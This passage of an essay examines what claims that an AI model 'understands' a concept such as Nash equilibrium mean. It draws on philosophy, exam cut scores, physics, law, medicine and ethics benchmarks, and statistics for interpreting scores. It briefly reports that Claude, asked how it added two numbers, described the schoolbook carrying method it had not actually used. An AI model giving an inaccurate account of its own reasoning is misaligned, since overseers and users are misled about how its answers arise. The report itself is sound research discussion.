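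People's interests set the standard by determining which features of understanding matter most. The philosopher Sven Delarivière, who treats understanding as an ability, names four: scope, sensitivity, stability and efficiency. For the invented model, scope would be the range of games it can solve. Sensitivity and stability match the two parts of Harding and Sharadin's test, which require the model's answer to change with the payoffs (sensitivity) but not with the wording (stability). Efficiency would be how much time and computing power the model needs. A lecturer with 300 homework sheets to check overnight needs an efficient model. A government that holds one big auction every ten years can wait a week for an answer, but it needs a model with much more scope.

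### What ascriptions are for

One argument for contextualism is based on why people ascribe understanding to each other. According to the philosophers whom Morales Carbonell surveys, they do so to identify good explainers, or people with a skill or expertise, so that others can defer to them. But people usually rely on someone for a particular task, such as teaching a class or analysing a trial. An ascription that ignored the task would be a poor guide to whom to rely on, so the standard for understanding should depend on the task.

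Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, make a similar argument about machines. They describe a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case, gets an intriguing diagnosis, and has to decide whether to trust it. A mathematical description of how the model works won't help her, because it would be just as true if the diagnosis were absurd. A 95% score on a diagnosis benchmark gives her some reason for trust, but a model can score 95% while relying heavily on superficial cues. She could check how the model did on similar real patients, but which patients count as similar depends on what disease this one has, which is what she asked the model to find out.

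Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the doctor needs to know whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments are related. She is asking about understanding, even if she avoids the word.

Queloz and Beckmann give an example of evidence that would help her. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, the symptoms of a pregnant patient and asked which other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The researchers traced this answer to a feature inside the model that represents preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When they suppressed that feature, the top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits an alternative diagnosis. So the model had apparently identified preeclampsia as a possible diagnosis and chosen the symptom on that basis. Even so, Queloz and Beckmann think the finding justifies trusting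 the model only for this type of diagnosis in this type of case.

They hold that saying a system understands something is partly a prediction about its future outputs, so the claim must specify a task and a range of cases. They also warn against inferring one ability from another. Claude added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. So a professor deciding whether to send students to an AI tutor can't infer from its clear explanations that it calculates the way it explains.

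This doesn't prove contextualism. Queloz and Beckmann define understanding the same way for every task, requiring that the output come from internal machinery that is sound for the task and controls the answer. An invariantist could accept this and say that "understands" always means the same thing but applies relative to a task, which speakers often leave unstated. If speakers always stated the task, the two sides would have very little left to argue about.

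Stokhof puts less weight on a common definition. People talk about explanations when they discuss why a friend is angry, what an experiment found and how calculus works. He thinks it would be odd to call one of these uses the real concept of explanation, since each suits its own practice. He calls concepts like this "travelling concepts" because they stay recognisably the same while some of their features change from one practice to another. His main example is understanding.

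He adds that when people apply the concept of understanding to a new kind of thing, they tend to carry over features of its old uses. In people, understanding is connected with caring, deliberating and choosing a response that suits the situation. Stokhof's watch reminds him to stand up every hour, even when he is ill, because it has no information about his illness and cannot decide what he should do instead. A customer who hears that a model "understands Nash equilibrium" may expect it to object when a question leaves out a payoff, as an economist would, but an exam with only well-posed questions gives no reason to expect that.

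### The case for a single standard

Invariantists think that contextualists confuse what is useful to say with what is true. Someone who says "There's nothing to eat in the house" may have rice and mustard in the cupboard. The sentence is false, but the listener learns what she needs to know. The head teacher's remark about Maya could likewise be false but close enough to the truth to be useful. Another invariantist might set the standard low enough that Maya does understand statistics. The institute's staff would then avoid saying so because it would wrongly suggest that she can analyse the trial. Morales Carbonell counts this second explanation among the moves open to invariantists, but it doesn't quite fit the case, because the manager actually said that Maya doesn't understand.

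Invariantists can also easily explain why people argue about AI, since on their view everyone is applying the same standard. When one researcher says that language models understand and another says they don't, each thinks the other is wrong. They cite experiments against each other and occasionally change their minds. If each had a different standard in mind, they would be like two people arguing on the phone about whether it is raining, one in London and the other in Madrid. Those two would stop as soon as they noticed, but the researchers carry on and expect the result to matter beyond their own conversation. Chen and colleagues note that evidence about machine understanding is used to support claims about how safe and intelligent systems are. It is hard to see how anyone could combine such evidence if "understanding" meant something different in each study.

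Variable standards also seem to help sellers make misleading claims. The invented company could apply the standard for first-year students, announce that its model has mastered Nash equilibrium, and publish the claim where banks and regulators will read it. If anyone complained, the company would answer that the claim was true by the standard it had in mind. Under a single demanding standard, the claim would be false wherever it appeared.

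The purpose of ascriptions can also support invariantism, because people pass ascriptions on. The head teacher's colleague may repeat the remark about Maya to a friend at the institute who doesn't know what class she was going to teach. A car-hire firm can rely on a driving licence without knowing what journeys the examiner had in mind, and a common standard for "understands" would be useful in the same way. This is probably the best argument for invariantism, because it accepts the contextualists' premise that ascriptions tell people whom to rely on.

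### How well the contextualist replies work

Contextualists can explain the apparent disagreement by saying that people sometimes change the subject without noticing. Morales Carbonell imagines Agatha, who wants to defend the view that mathematical objects exist. She studies a well-known argument for it, accepts the premises and thinks the argument is valid, but it doesn't support its conclusion. Suppose she did not understand the argument, because otherwise she would have seen the flaw. Other people may still say that she did, but they have switched from talking about the argument to talking about certain features of it, which she did understand.

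We can check whether a dispute about AI is like this by asking both sides which task they mean. If one means textbook games and the other means advice to governments, and each accepts the other's claim once the task is specified, the dispute is over. If both mean textbook games and one suspects that the model memorised the answers, they disagree about the facts. Contextualism allows for such a disagreement because both sides share a standard.

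The reply doesn't explain why researchers fail to notice that they mean different things by "understand", when a basketball coach and a children's doctor would see at once that they mean different things by "tall". Contextualists have to say that speakers are partly unaware of how their own word works, which is awkward for a theory based on how people use it. They can add that some disputes are about which standard to adopt. Someone who says that no language model understands anything may be urging others to demand more before they use the word. That seems true of much of the public argument, and no benchmark score could settle a dispute of that kind.

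Morales Carbonell's own proposal is a form of relativism, in which the truth of an ascription depends partly on the context of the person assessing it, who may not be the person who made it. The manager at the institute can then correctly call the head teacher's remark false, although the head teacher made no mistake at the school. To keep this from justifying any verdict, Morales Carbonell requires the evaluation to fit the task. He allows incompatible understandings of the same work of art, but he thinks a task in science should have only one appropriate way of evaluating people, so that if two people reach different results, at least one is mistaken. Game theory belongs with science here, because whether a cell in a payoff table is an equilibrium is not a matter of interpretation.

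Contextualists can answer the worry about a seller who picks an easy standard, because speakers don't choose the context privately. A shop that sells tiny eggs as "large" can't defend itself by saying that it meant large for quail eggs. The philosopher Henk de Regt, whose theory of scientific understanding Morales Carbonell discusses, holds that scientific communities root their standards in shared practices, so one person can't change them at will. Professions also write some of their standards down. Stokhof likewise calls his view pluralism without relativism, because wrong uses of a concept remain possible. He thinks that nature limits which practices people can have, and that every practice needs a point.

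Stokhof's limits do little to constrain the company's choice of standard, since selling software is a practice with a point and no fact of nature rules out a low standard. The better objection to the company's defence is that it knew readers would rely on the claim for their own purposes. But those purposes differ, and an advertisement may reach thousands of people with no task in common. In that case, contextualists should probably say that "our model has mastered Nash equilibrium" makes no definite claim until the company names a task. That is a strange thing to say about an ordinary sentence, but it does stop the company from defending its claim by appealing to an easy standard.

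Invariantism protects customers less than it seems to. Its defenders have to say where the single standard lies. If it is low, the advertisement is true but still misleads the bank. If it is high enough for every use, very few economists have mastered Nash equilibrium, and honest companies could hardly ever use the word. A driving licence avoids this problem because an authority defined the test and listed on the licence the vehicles it covers. No authority has done this for "mastered", so whoever uses the word has to specify the test and the uses it covers.

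### A higher standard or more evidence

People also ask for more evidence when a mistake would do more harm, and this is easily confused with raising the standard. Suppose a lecturer uses the model to check weekly practice sheets, then considers using it to mark the final exam that decides who stays on the course. The questions are of the same kind, and in both cases the model must find the equilibria of two-player games at least, say, 90% of the time. A wrong mark does far more damage in the final exam, so the lecturer should want to be surer that the model meets that same standard.

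Let *p* be the probability that the model meets the standard. Suppose that by relying on the model, the lecturer gains 1 unit if it does and loses *L* units if it doesn't. She gains on average when *p* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, which simplifies to *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). If *L* is 1 for the practice sheets, she needs to be more than 50% sure. If *L* is 19 for the final exam, she needs to be more than 95% sure. Evidence that makes her 80% sure is therefore enough for the sheets but not for the exam.

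She can close that gap by testing the model on more questions of the same kind. This won't work for someone who needs a different ability, because more payoff tables still wouldn't test it.

The manager is confident that Maya can't analyse the trial, and more proof that she can teach the textbook would not change his mind. This counts against the invariantist explanation, which would be that the institute wants more evidence before it says that she understands statistics.

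### Homework and auctions

Suppose two people read the same report about the invented model, which scored 92 without tools on an exam made up entirely of two-player payoff tables. One is the lecturer, who wants a tool to check first-year homework. The other is a government official who wants an adviser on the rules for an upcoming radio licence auction. Both say, "This model has mastered Nash equilibrium."

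The lecturer's homework consists of two-player tables like those in the exam. If the model is reliable on such tables, her claim is true by the standard of her task, and the score is good evidence for it. But the claim would be false if all eight errors were on mixed strategies and half the homework is about them, because the model wouldn't have mastered what she needs. The exam tested only whether the model can solve games, not whether it can find the mistake in a student's working. Solving games is enough if she only wants to compare final answers.

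The official needs the model to work with games that look nothing like these tables. Suppose two telephone companies will each submit one sealed bid for the licence. Each knows what the licence is worth to itself but not to its rival, and each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90 million. In a first-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays what it bid. If one company expects the other to bid half its value, the rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 45 million, so a bid of *b* million wins with probability *b*/45. A company that values the licence at *v* million then has an expected profit of (*v* − *b*) × *b*/45 million, which is highest when *b* = *v*/2. When both companies bid half their value, neither can do better by changing its bidding rule alone, so this is an equilibrium. The higher of the two values is 60 million on average, and the winner bids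 half its value, so the government can expect to receive 30 million.

In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins but pays the loser's bid. It is then an equilibrium for both companies to bid exactly what the licence is worth to them. The lower of the two values is 30 million on average, so the government can again expect 30 million.

Suppose the model assumes that companies bid their full value under either rule. It will forecast 60 million from the first-price auction and 30 million from the second-price one, and recommend the first. The government will then receive, on average, 30 million less than forecast. The exam could not have revealed this mistake, because its tables showed every payoff of both players. A good adviser would also warn the official that the second-price auction has an equilibrium in which the government earns nothing, because one company always bids 90 million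 and the other always bids nothing. The loser has no reason to bid more, since it could win only by paying at least as much as the licence is worth to it.

If the model is reliable on homework and makes this mistake about auctions, the rival views judge the two sentences as follows:

| | Lecturer: "It has mastered Nash equilibrium" | Official: "It has mastered Nash equilibrium" |
|---|---|---|
| **Contextualism** | True | False |
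| **Invariantism with a low standard** | True | True but misleading |
| **Invariantism with a high standard** | False but harmless | False |

Every row of the table leads to the same practical advice, which is to use the model for the homework and another adviser for the auction. The table also assumes that we know how the model handles auctions. An official who has only the score doesn't know that, so she can't tell whether her sentence is true. The model might analyse auctions well, but 92 right answers about payoff tables give her very little reason to think so.

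### Quoting an ascription in another setting

The lecturer is pleased with the tool and writes to the company, "It has mastered Nash equilibrium." The company puts her sentence on its website with her name and university, where the official reads it. On the contextualist view, the lecturer told the truth and the company quoted her word for word, yet the official now believes something false.

Similarly, anyone who passes on the message "I'll do it tomorrow" a day later has to change "tomorrow" to "today", or it will mislead. But with "mastered", nothing in the sentence shows the company or the official that it needs adjusting. Morales Carbonell observes that people who can't ask what task someone was engaged in have to guess from whatever traces they have, and often guess wrong. Here the main clue is a university lecturer's name, so the official might think of research on auctions rather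 than first-year homework.

The mistake can also go the other way. If the official tries the model and tells a newspaper that it "doesn't understand Nash equilibrium", the lecturer may give up a tool that works well for her. Sceptics make the same error as the company when they cite a failure at a hard task as proof that a model lacks a concept altogether.

The lecturer could have prevented this by writing, "It reliably finds the equilibria in the two-player games I set my first-year students." Contextualists and invariantists can agree on whether that claim is true, and the official can see that it isn't about auctions. The lecturer would still have to decide how many right answers count as "reliably".

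## Set the passing mark: what disciplines require

Long before anyone tested a language model, universities and licensing boards had to decide how many right answers were enough to pass. They call the lowest passing mark a cut score. One common way to set it is the Angoff method, named after William Angoff, an American psychologist who described it in 1971.

### The Angoff method

A panel of people who teach or practise the subject first agrees on a description of a candidate who is only just good enough to pass. Each judge then estimates, for every exam item, the probability that this candidate would answer it correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects the candidate to get, and the cut score is the average of these sums. Panels often discuss their estimates, look at how real candidates did, and then estimate again.

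Suppose a panel of game theory lecturers looks at four sample items from the invented company's exam and agrees on these estimates:

| Item, each about a two-player payoff table | Probability that a barely competent student gets it right |
|---|---|
| Say whether a marked cell is an equilibrium | 0.9 |
| Find the only pure-strategy equilibrium | 0.8 |
| Find every pure-strategy equilibrium when there are several | 0.7 |
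| Work out the mixed-strategy equilibrium | 0.6 |

The estimates add up to 3.0 out of 4, which gives a cut score of 75%. Four items would make a poor exam, because a student with a 50% chance of answering each correctly would get three or more right 31% of the time. The same student would almost never get 75 right out of 100 such items. If the estimates for the whole exam also average 0.75, the model's 92 is well above the cut score.

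The lecturers can make these estimates because they have taught hundreds of students and can imagine a barely competent one. They assume that she went to the classes, did the exercises, hasn't seen the exam questions before and works without help. The course also taught her things that the exam leaves out, so if she passes, she can probably do some of those too, such as noticing when a question omits a payoff. Any of this may be false of a model. The lecturers can't imagine a barely competent model instead, because they don't have the same experience of teaching models.

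A single cut score would also pass a model that fails all eight items on mixed strategies. A student with an independent 0.6 chance of answering each item correctly would miss all eight about once in 1,500 exams. A real student who skipped the week on mixed strategies might miss them all too, but her homework would probably have revealed the problem earlier. The lecturers have no homework from the model, so they should set a minimum mark for each topic as well as for the whole exam.

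### Physics

Physics teachers can find such gaps with the Force Concept Inventory, a well-known multiple-choice test of Newtonian mechanics that David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992. Its wrong options come from mistakes that students make. For example, when a heavy lorry hits a small car, the two exert equal forces on each other by Newton's third law, but many students think the lorry exerts the greater force. Students who can calculate accelerations from a formula often still choose the lorry, so the test can expose a misunderstanding that ordinary exam problems miss.

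*Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025) counts 33 shared translations of the inventory. Teachers mostly use it to find out how well a course worked, but in 1995 Hestenes and Ibrahim Halloun proposed two marks for interpreting a student's score, 60% as the point where a student begins to think in Newtonian terms and 85% as mastery.

GPT-4 got more than 80% of the inventory right, but the questions and answers had been available for decades, so the model may have seen them in training. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, avoided that problem with a new 21-item test that nobody had put online. It covers how motion looks from different moving viewpoints. They gave each item 30 times to three models that were current in December 2025, and compared the results with those of 267 first-year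 physics students:

| | Average score | Items right every time | Items right less than half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 97% | 17 | 0 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 89% | 16 | 3 |
| **GPT-5.2, reasoning off** | 73% | 10 | 5 |
| **Students** | 62% | 0 | 7 |

With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5.2 scored 85–86%. If we borrow the 85% mark from the older inventory, all three models can reach mastery.

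But GPT-5.2 got one item wrong all 30 times, although about 84% of the students got it right. In it, Alice is on a boat moving along a river while a drone flies straight across. From the boat, the drone also drifts backwards, so Alice sees it move faster than someone on the bank does. If the boat travels at 3 metres per second and the drone at 4, Alice sees the drone move at 5. GPT-5.2 always answered that you couldn't tell who sees the drone move faster without knowing the speeds. It had misread the drawing as showing the drone flying partly in the boat's direction, and its physics was correct for that scene. Turning the reasoning mode on barely helped.

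The model's mistake was in reading the picture, so this is arguably not a failure to understand relative motion, but a student who uses the model as a tutor would still get the wrong answer every time. By contrast, on an item about liquid on a slope, Gemini 3 Flash described the drawing wrongly in 23 of 30 attempts but answered correctly in all of them, because its mistake affected only one of the wrong options.

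Tufino and colleagues found that the models' most common wrong answers often differed from the students'. Exams for people rely on human patterns of error, so wrong options based on students' misconceptions may miss a model's mistakes.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians ask candidates for a proof so that a lucky answer doesn't get full marks. A student who has mastered a concept should be able to show why a true statement about it holds and give a counterexample to a false one.

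The definition of a Nash equilibrium only requires that no player would do *better* by switching. The statement "In a Nash equilibrium, each player would do worse by switching" sounds similar but is false. If every payoff in a game is 1, every cell is an equilibrium, and nobody loses anything by switching. Someone who had only solved textbook tables might never notice the difference.

Suppose one of a player's strategies earns her strictly more than any other, whatever the other players do. The student has to prove that the player uses this strategy in every equilibrium. If she played anything else, even some of the time, she could earn more by switching to this strategy, so the outcome would not be an equilibrium. A student who can write this proof knows something about games she has never seen, because it applies to every game in which a player has such a strategy.

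Early in 2025, language models did well in mathematics contests that mark only the final answer, but much worse when they had to write proofs. Ivo Petrov and colleagues gave several models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad and had experts mark the written solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%, and every other model scored below 5%. It would have been a mistake to treat the gap they found in March as a permanent limit. In July, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a model had earned a gold-medal score, 35 points out of 42, with written proofs for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

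A proof is better evidence of mastery than an answer, but a model could reproduce a published proof. Examiners therefore need new statements, and should include some false ones to see whether the model "proves" those too.

### Law

American states require more than a passing exam score to practise law. Most require a law degree, a separate test of professional ethics and a character check. The bar exam includes essays and practical tasks as well as multiple-choice questions. In England and Wales, new solicitors also need two years of work experience.

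The claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% goes back to March 2023, when OpenAI reported a score of about 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states share. That was above the pass mark in every state that used the exam, but the percentile got most of the attention. In 2024 Eric Martínez published a re-evaluation. He found that the percentile seemed to come from exams held in February, when many of the candidates are people who failed the previous July. He estimated how GPT-4 would rank against other groups:

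| Compared with | Whole exam | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| **All July candidates** | below the 69th percentile | about the 48th |
| **First-time candidates** | about the 62nd | about the 42nd |
| **Candidates who passed** | about the 48th | about the 15th |

GPT-4's score was the same in every row. A percentile depends on who else took the exam, while a cut score depends on what the examiners think a competent candidate can do. Martínez also questioned the essay marks because the graders had not followed the official procedure. Even if the marks were right, GPT-4 had met only one of the conditions for becoming a lawyer.

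### Medicine

Medical schools have worked out more fully than most what a written exam leaves out. In 1990 the American medical educator George Miller arranged the assessment of doctors as a pyramid with four levels. Game theory has no such scheme, but it is easy to invent one:

| Level | For a doctor | For Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows** | Recalls facts in a written test | States the definition |
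| **Knows how** | Works through a case on paper | Finds the equilibria in a payoff table |
| **Shows how** | Examines an actor who plays a patient | Questions an actor who plays a shopkeeper, then recommends a price |
| **Does** | Treats real patients | Advises real shops |

Written exams mostly test the two lower levels, so the invented model's score of 92 is evidence that it has reached the "knows how" level. A person can do well at that level and still fail to ask the shopkeeper whether she has a rival.

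For the top level, many medical schools and hospitals use entrustable professional activities, an idea that the Dutch educator Olle ten Cate introduced in 2005. Each is a piece of real work, such as taking a patient's history or handing a patient over at the end of a shift. A supervisor decides how much help a trainee needs with it. At first the trainee may only watch. Later she does the work with the supervisor in the room, then with the supervisor on call, then alone, and finally she supervises others. The supervisor considers the trainee's skill, whether she admits mistakes, and whether she knows when to ask for help. Trust is decided separately for each activity, so a trainee may be fully trusted with one and still need close supervision for another.

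Tests of models have also moved up the pyramid. In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2 answered 86.5% of a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, although some models do worse when researchers alter the answer options. In 2025 Tao Tu and colleagues at Google published a "shows how" test of AMIE, a language model for medical conversations. Actors played patients in 159 cases and typed messages to AMIE and to primary care doctors. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. Doctors don't usually see patients by typing, and nobody could do a physical examination. Still, this is much better evidence of clinical ability than another multiple-choice score. Evidence for "does" has to come from patients or doctors using a model in practice.

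### Ethics

Competent people disagree about many moral questions, so examiners can't mark a candidate's verdicts against an agreed list. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, point out that predicting what most people would say isn't good enough either. A system that predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions, mistakes included, would not be good at arithmetic.

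In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing moral competence. Moral competence means giving acceptable answers because of the considerations that matter morally, while moral performance requires only that the answers be acceptable. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) explain the roadmap's "facsimile problem", which is that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning but lack stable commitments underneath.

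The roadmap recommends testing models on new cases they can't have read about, and making small changes to each case. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of one co-author's university, gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should therefore pass Harding and Sharadin's two-part test by changing its judgement for the surprise party but not for the day. The co-author, philosopher Joshua May, doesn't think current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

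Kilov and colleagues divide moral competence into five abilities: noticing the features of a situation that matter morally, weighing them, giving reasons why they matter, reaching an overall judgement, and recognising when more information is needed. They gave 12 published moral cases to six models and to members of the public. About 590 other people compared the answers in pairs, without knowing who had written them. Four of the models did better than the public at noticing what matters, and no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five abilities.

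Published cases usually leave out irrelevant details and use words like "steal" and "lie", which point to what matters. For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new cases without such words and buried the important facts among irrelevant ones. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at noticing what matters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and its reported result implies that a judge would have preferred its answer to the human one about 41% of the time. The gap is moderate, and the human answers had an advantage because the researchers had picked the best of several for each case.

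The second experiment also included professional philosophers, who did no better than the public on any of the five abilities. Perhaps training in philosophy doesn't help with everyday cases, or perhaps judges without that training can't recognise when it does. Either way, it seems hard to use this test to set a passing mark at "expert level".

The second experiment used different cases from the first, so it can't show that irrelevant details caused the drop. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models 1,000 cases, each with and without distractions such as irrelevant details or an unrelated conversation. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. This is good evidence that newer models can ignore distractions. It doesn't show that the lists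 were right, because a model could overlook the same important fact both times. As evidence that the lists were right, the researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people on cases without distractions.

#### Whether the low scores were fair

Another sceptical result comes from MoReBench, a benchmark of moral dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points that a good analysis should make. Leading models covered only about 60–75% of these points. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) object that nobody knows what a competent person would score, because the philosophers wrote the lists but never had to write the analyses. In Angoff's terms, MoReBench had a marking scheme but no estimate of what a barely competent candidate would score.

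Zhu and Lazar therefore gave the models the philosophers' task. On 100 dilemmas, lists by three leading models covered 84–89% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the original points were too specific to meet MoReBench's own instructions, which asked for points that most good answers would include. After they had one model rewrite these points and a second check the changes, the average score across 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

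The objection about the missing human score is convincing, but the new scores are harder to interpret. Vaguer points are easier to satisfy, whoever writes the answer. A very small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, covered 81% of the philosophers' points in its own lists, almost as much as the leading models, so listing them may not require much moral competence. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their results don't show whether a model's recommendation follows from its reasoning, and that a model could do well in their study and still fail in messier situations.

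Seth Lazar, who worked on all three studies, argues in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that good reasoning about single written cases is now "either solved or solvable". He thinks the harder problem is whether a model's judgements make sense together. He also distinguishes recognising moral reasons from acting on them, and says his group has mostly studied recognition.

Libert and colleagues came closer to testing how models act. In one scenario, a model monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. It is under instructions to wait for a legal review, but waiting may let the chemicals spread. Either choice is defensible, so the researchers measured only whether the model chose consistently. They wrote five versions of the scenario with the same facts in different words, and raised the danger in five steps. A consistent model may switch from waiting to acting as the danger grows,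 but it shouldn't switch back, and the wording shouldn't affect its choice.

None of the nine leading models tested was consistent across all three scenarios. In the most extreme case, rewording alone changed how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points. These findings are compatible with the more optimistic results, since a model could list the same considerations every time and still choose differently.

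They also score four properties, including stability under rewording, and combine the scores with a geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. A model that scores 1 on three properties and 0 on the other gets 0 overall, where an ordinary average would give it 0.75. That suits moral decisions, because doing well on three requirements doesn't make up for ignoring the fourth.

### Whether to use a discipline's standard for a model

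If the invented company borrows the lecturers' cut score, customers can see where the mark came from, and the company can't change it after seeing the result. Disciplines have usually tested their standards on thousands of people, and teachers and candidates have complained about the bad questions for years. A new benchmark has had much less testing and criticism. MoReBench's points came from professional philosophers, but nearly half of those points still broke the benchmark's own rule, according to the models that checked them.

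The main argument against applying a discipline's pass mark to an AI system is that the mark assumes a human candidate. A medical board can accept an imperfect exam score because the candidate has also spent years in hospitals, where supervisors would probably have noticed if she couldn't talk to patients. Similarly, a law graduate has written essays for teachers who knew her. If a company gives an AI system only the exam, it lacks much of the evidence that made the pass mark reasonable, and raising the mark doesn't replace that evidence.

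On balance, a discipline's standard is a better starting point than one the company invents, provided the company claims only the part of the standard its model has met. "Our model scored 92 on an exam that lecturers would pass first-year students on at 75" is a clear claim that anyone can check. To claim that the model has mastered Nash equilibrium as a working economist has, the company would need evidence from the upper levels of the pyramid, such as a trial in which economists watch the model advise shops and record when it needs correcting.

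Game theory has no licensing board, so the company would have to recruit the panel itself. It should ask the lecturers for their estimates before telling them the model's score. A lecturer who knows the model got 92 may find it hard to say that a barely competent student would get 95.

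## Work out what a score supports beyond the questions asked

Suppose the lecturers settle on a pass mark of 75. The invented model scored 92, but customers will bring it games that the exam left out. If the company drew its 100 questions at random from a much larger pool, another draw would probably have produced a slightly different score, and we can calculate how different.

### How far 92 out of 100 reaches

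Let *p* be the share of the whole pool that the model would answer correctly. We don't know *p*, but we can work out which scores would be likely for any value of it. On exams of *n* questions, the proportion answered correctly varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard deviations of *p*. If *p* were 0.85, the standard deviation on 100 questions would be about 0.036, so the model would usually score between 78 and 92. If *p* were 0.959, it would usually score between 92 and nearly 100.

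The 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 85% to 96%, because any accuracy in that range makes 92 an unsurprising score. Its ends are the two solutions of |0.92 − *p*| = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100). If the company kept drawing new exams and calculating an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true accuracy. This interval lies well above the pass mark, so a lucky draw of questions is a poor explanation for the pass. But a customer who needs 90% accuracy can't tell whether she would get it. Even 368 right answers out of 400, which is also 92%, would only narrow the interval to 89–94%.

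Showing very high reliability takes far more questions. Suppose a customer wants to be sure that the model is right at least 99% of the time. A model that is right exactly 99% of the time has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of answering 100 questions in a row correctly, and slightly worse models do so nearly as often, so a perfect score on 100 questions isn't enough. The 99% model's chance of a perfect score falls below 5% at 299 questions, so the customer needs about 300 answers without an error. If the model makes one mistake, she needs 473 answers in total.

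### When the calculation fails

The interval assumes that the company chose its questions at random, which few benchmark developers do. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts, in which only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for even some of their questions. The paper mentions AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it wouldn't predict how the model does with larger numbers. Textbook problems also tend to use payoffs such as 2 and 3, but a real shop's profits are rarely such simple numbers.

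The calculation also treats each question as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the exam had only 25 games with four questions about each, and the model got all four right when it understood a game and all four wrong when it misread one. A score of 92 then means 23 games out of 25, and the interval widens to 75–98%. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe a subtler form of this problem. A question can be worded in many ways, but a benchmark usually has only one wording of each, all written by the same few people. A model that happens to do well with their style will do well throughout the exam.

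Finally, the answer key has to be right. FrontierMath is a benchmark of mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked for Epoch AI, a research organisation. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the problems, and Epoch released a second version in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

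Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". Every model's score rose on the corrected version, but the ranking of the models stayed similar. The old version was therefore a reasonable guide to which model was better at mathematics, but not to how good each model was, which is what a claim of mastery is about. If eight of the 100 answers in the invented company's key were wrong, a model that solved every game correctly would score 92, and the interval of 85–96% would exclude its true accuracy of 100%. Adding more questions from the same examiners would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

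### Mastery or imitation

Even with a perfect key and a random draw, the interval describes only how often the model is right. A model without mastery might be right just as often, for example because it saw similar games in training. We'll call such a model an imitator. To weigh a score of 92 as evidence of mastery, we need to compare how likely a model with mastery is to get that score with how likely an imitator is to get it.

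Suppose a model that has mastered the concept gets 95% of such questions right, since even experts make mistakes, and an imitator gets 85%. The chance that a model with accuracy *a* gets exactly 92 of 100 right is a constant times *a*⁹² × (1 − *a*)⁸. The constant cancels when we divide the first model's chance by the imitator's, which leaves (0.95/0.85)⁹² × (0.05/0.15)⁸, or about 4.2. A model with mastery is therefore about 4 times as likely as an imitator to get this score.

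Now suppose the imitator is better and gets 92% right. The ratio becomes (0.95/0.92)⁹² × (0.05/0.08)⁸, or about 0.45, so the score now favours the imitator by about 2 to 1:

| | Accuracy | Chance of exactly 92 right |
|---|---|---|
| **Model with mastery** | 95% | 6.5% |
| **Weaker imitator** | 85% | 1.5% |
| **Better imitator** | 92% | 14.6% |

A customer who gave the model a 20% chance of having mastered the concept before the exam should multiply her odds, 1 to 4, by the ratio. Her 20% rises to about 51% if the alternative is the weaker imitator, but falls to 10% if it is the better one. The model gave the same answers in both cases, so anyone who cites a score as evidence of mastery should also say what a system without mastery would have scored.

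The accuracies in this example are made up, but the company could estimate the imitator's accuracy by writing a program that copies the solution from the textbook game most similar to each question, much as LOOK-UP did with falling objects. A score of 92 is impressive if this program scores 60, but the exam was badly chosen if the program scores 91.

In that case, it would take many more questions of the same kind to tell mastery from imitation, and no number would be enough if the imitator were as accurate as an expert. Questions that the two would answer differently are more useful. The company could take well-known games and change a payoff in each so that the equilibrium moves. Suppose a model with mastery still gets 95% of these right, while an imitator that often repeats the old solution gets 50%. Nine right answers out of ten would then favour mastery by (0.95/0.5)⁹ × (0.05/0.5), or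 about 32 to 1, which is much stronger evidence than the whole exam gave.

### Wrong answers and ridiculous answers

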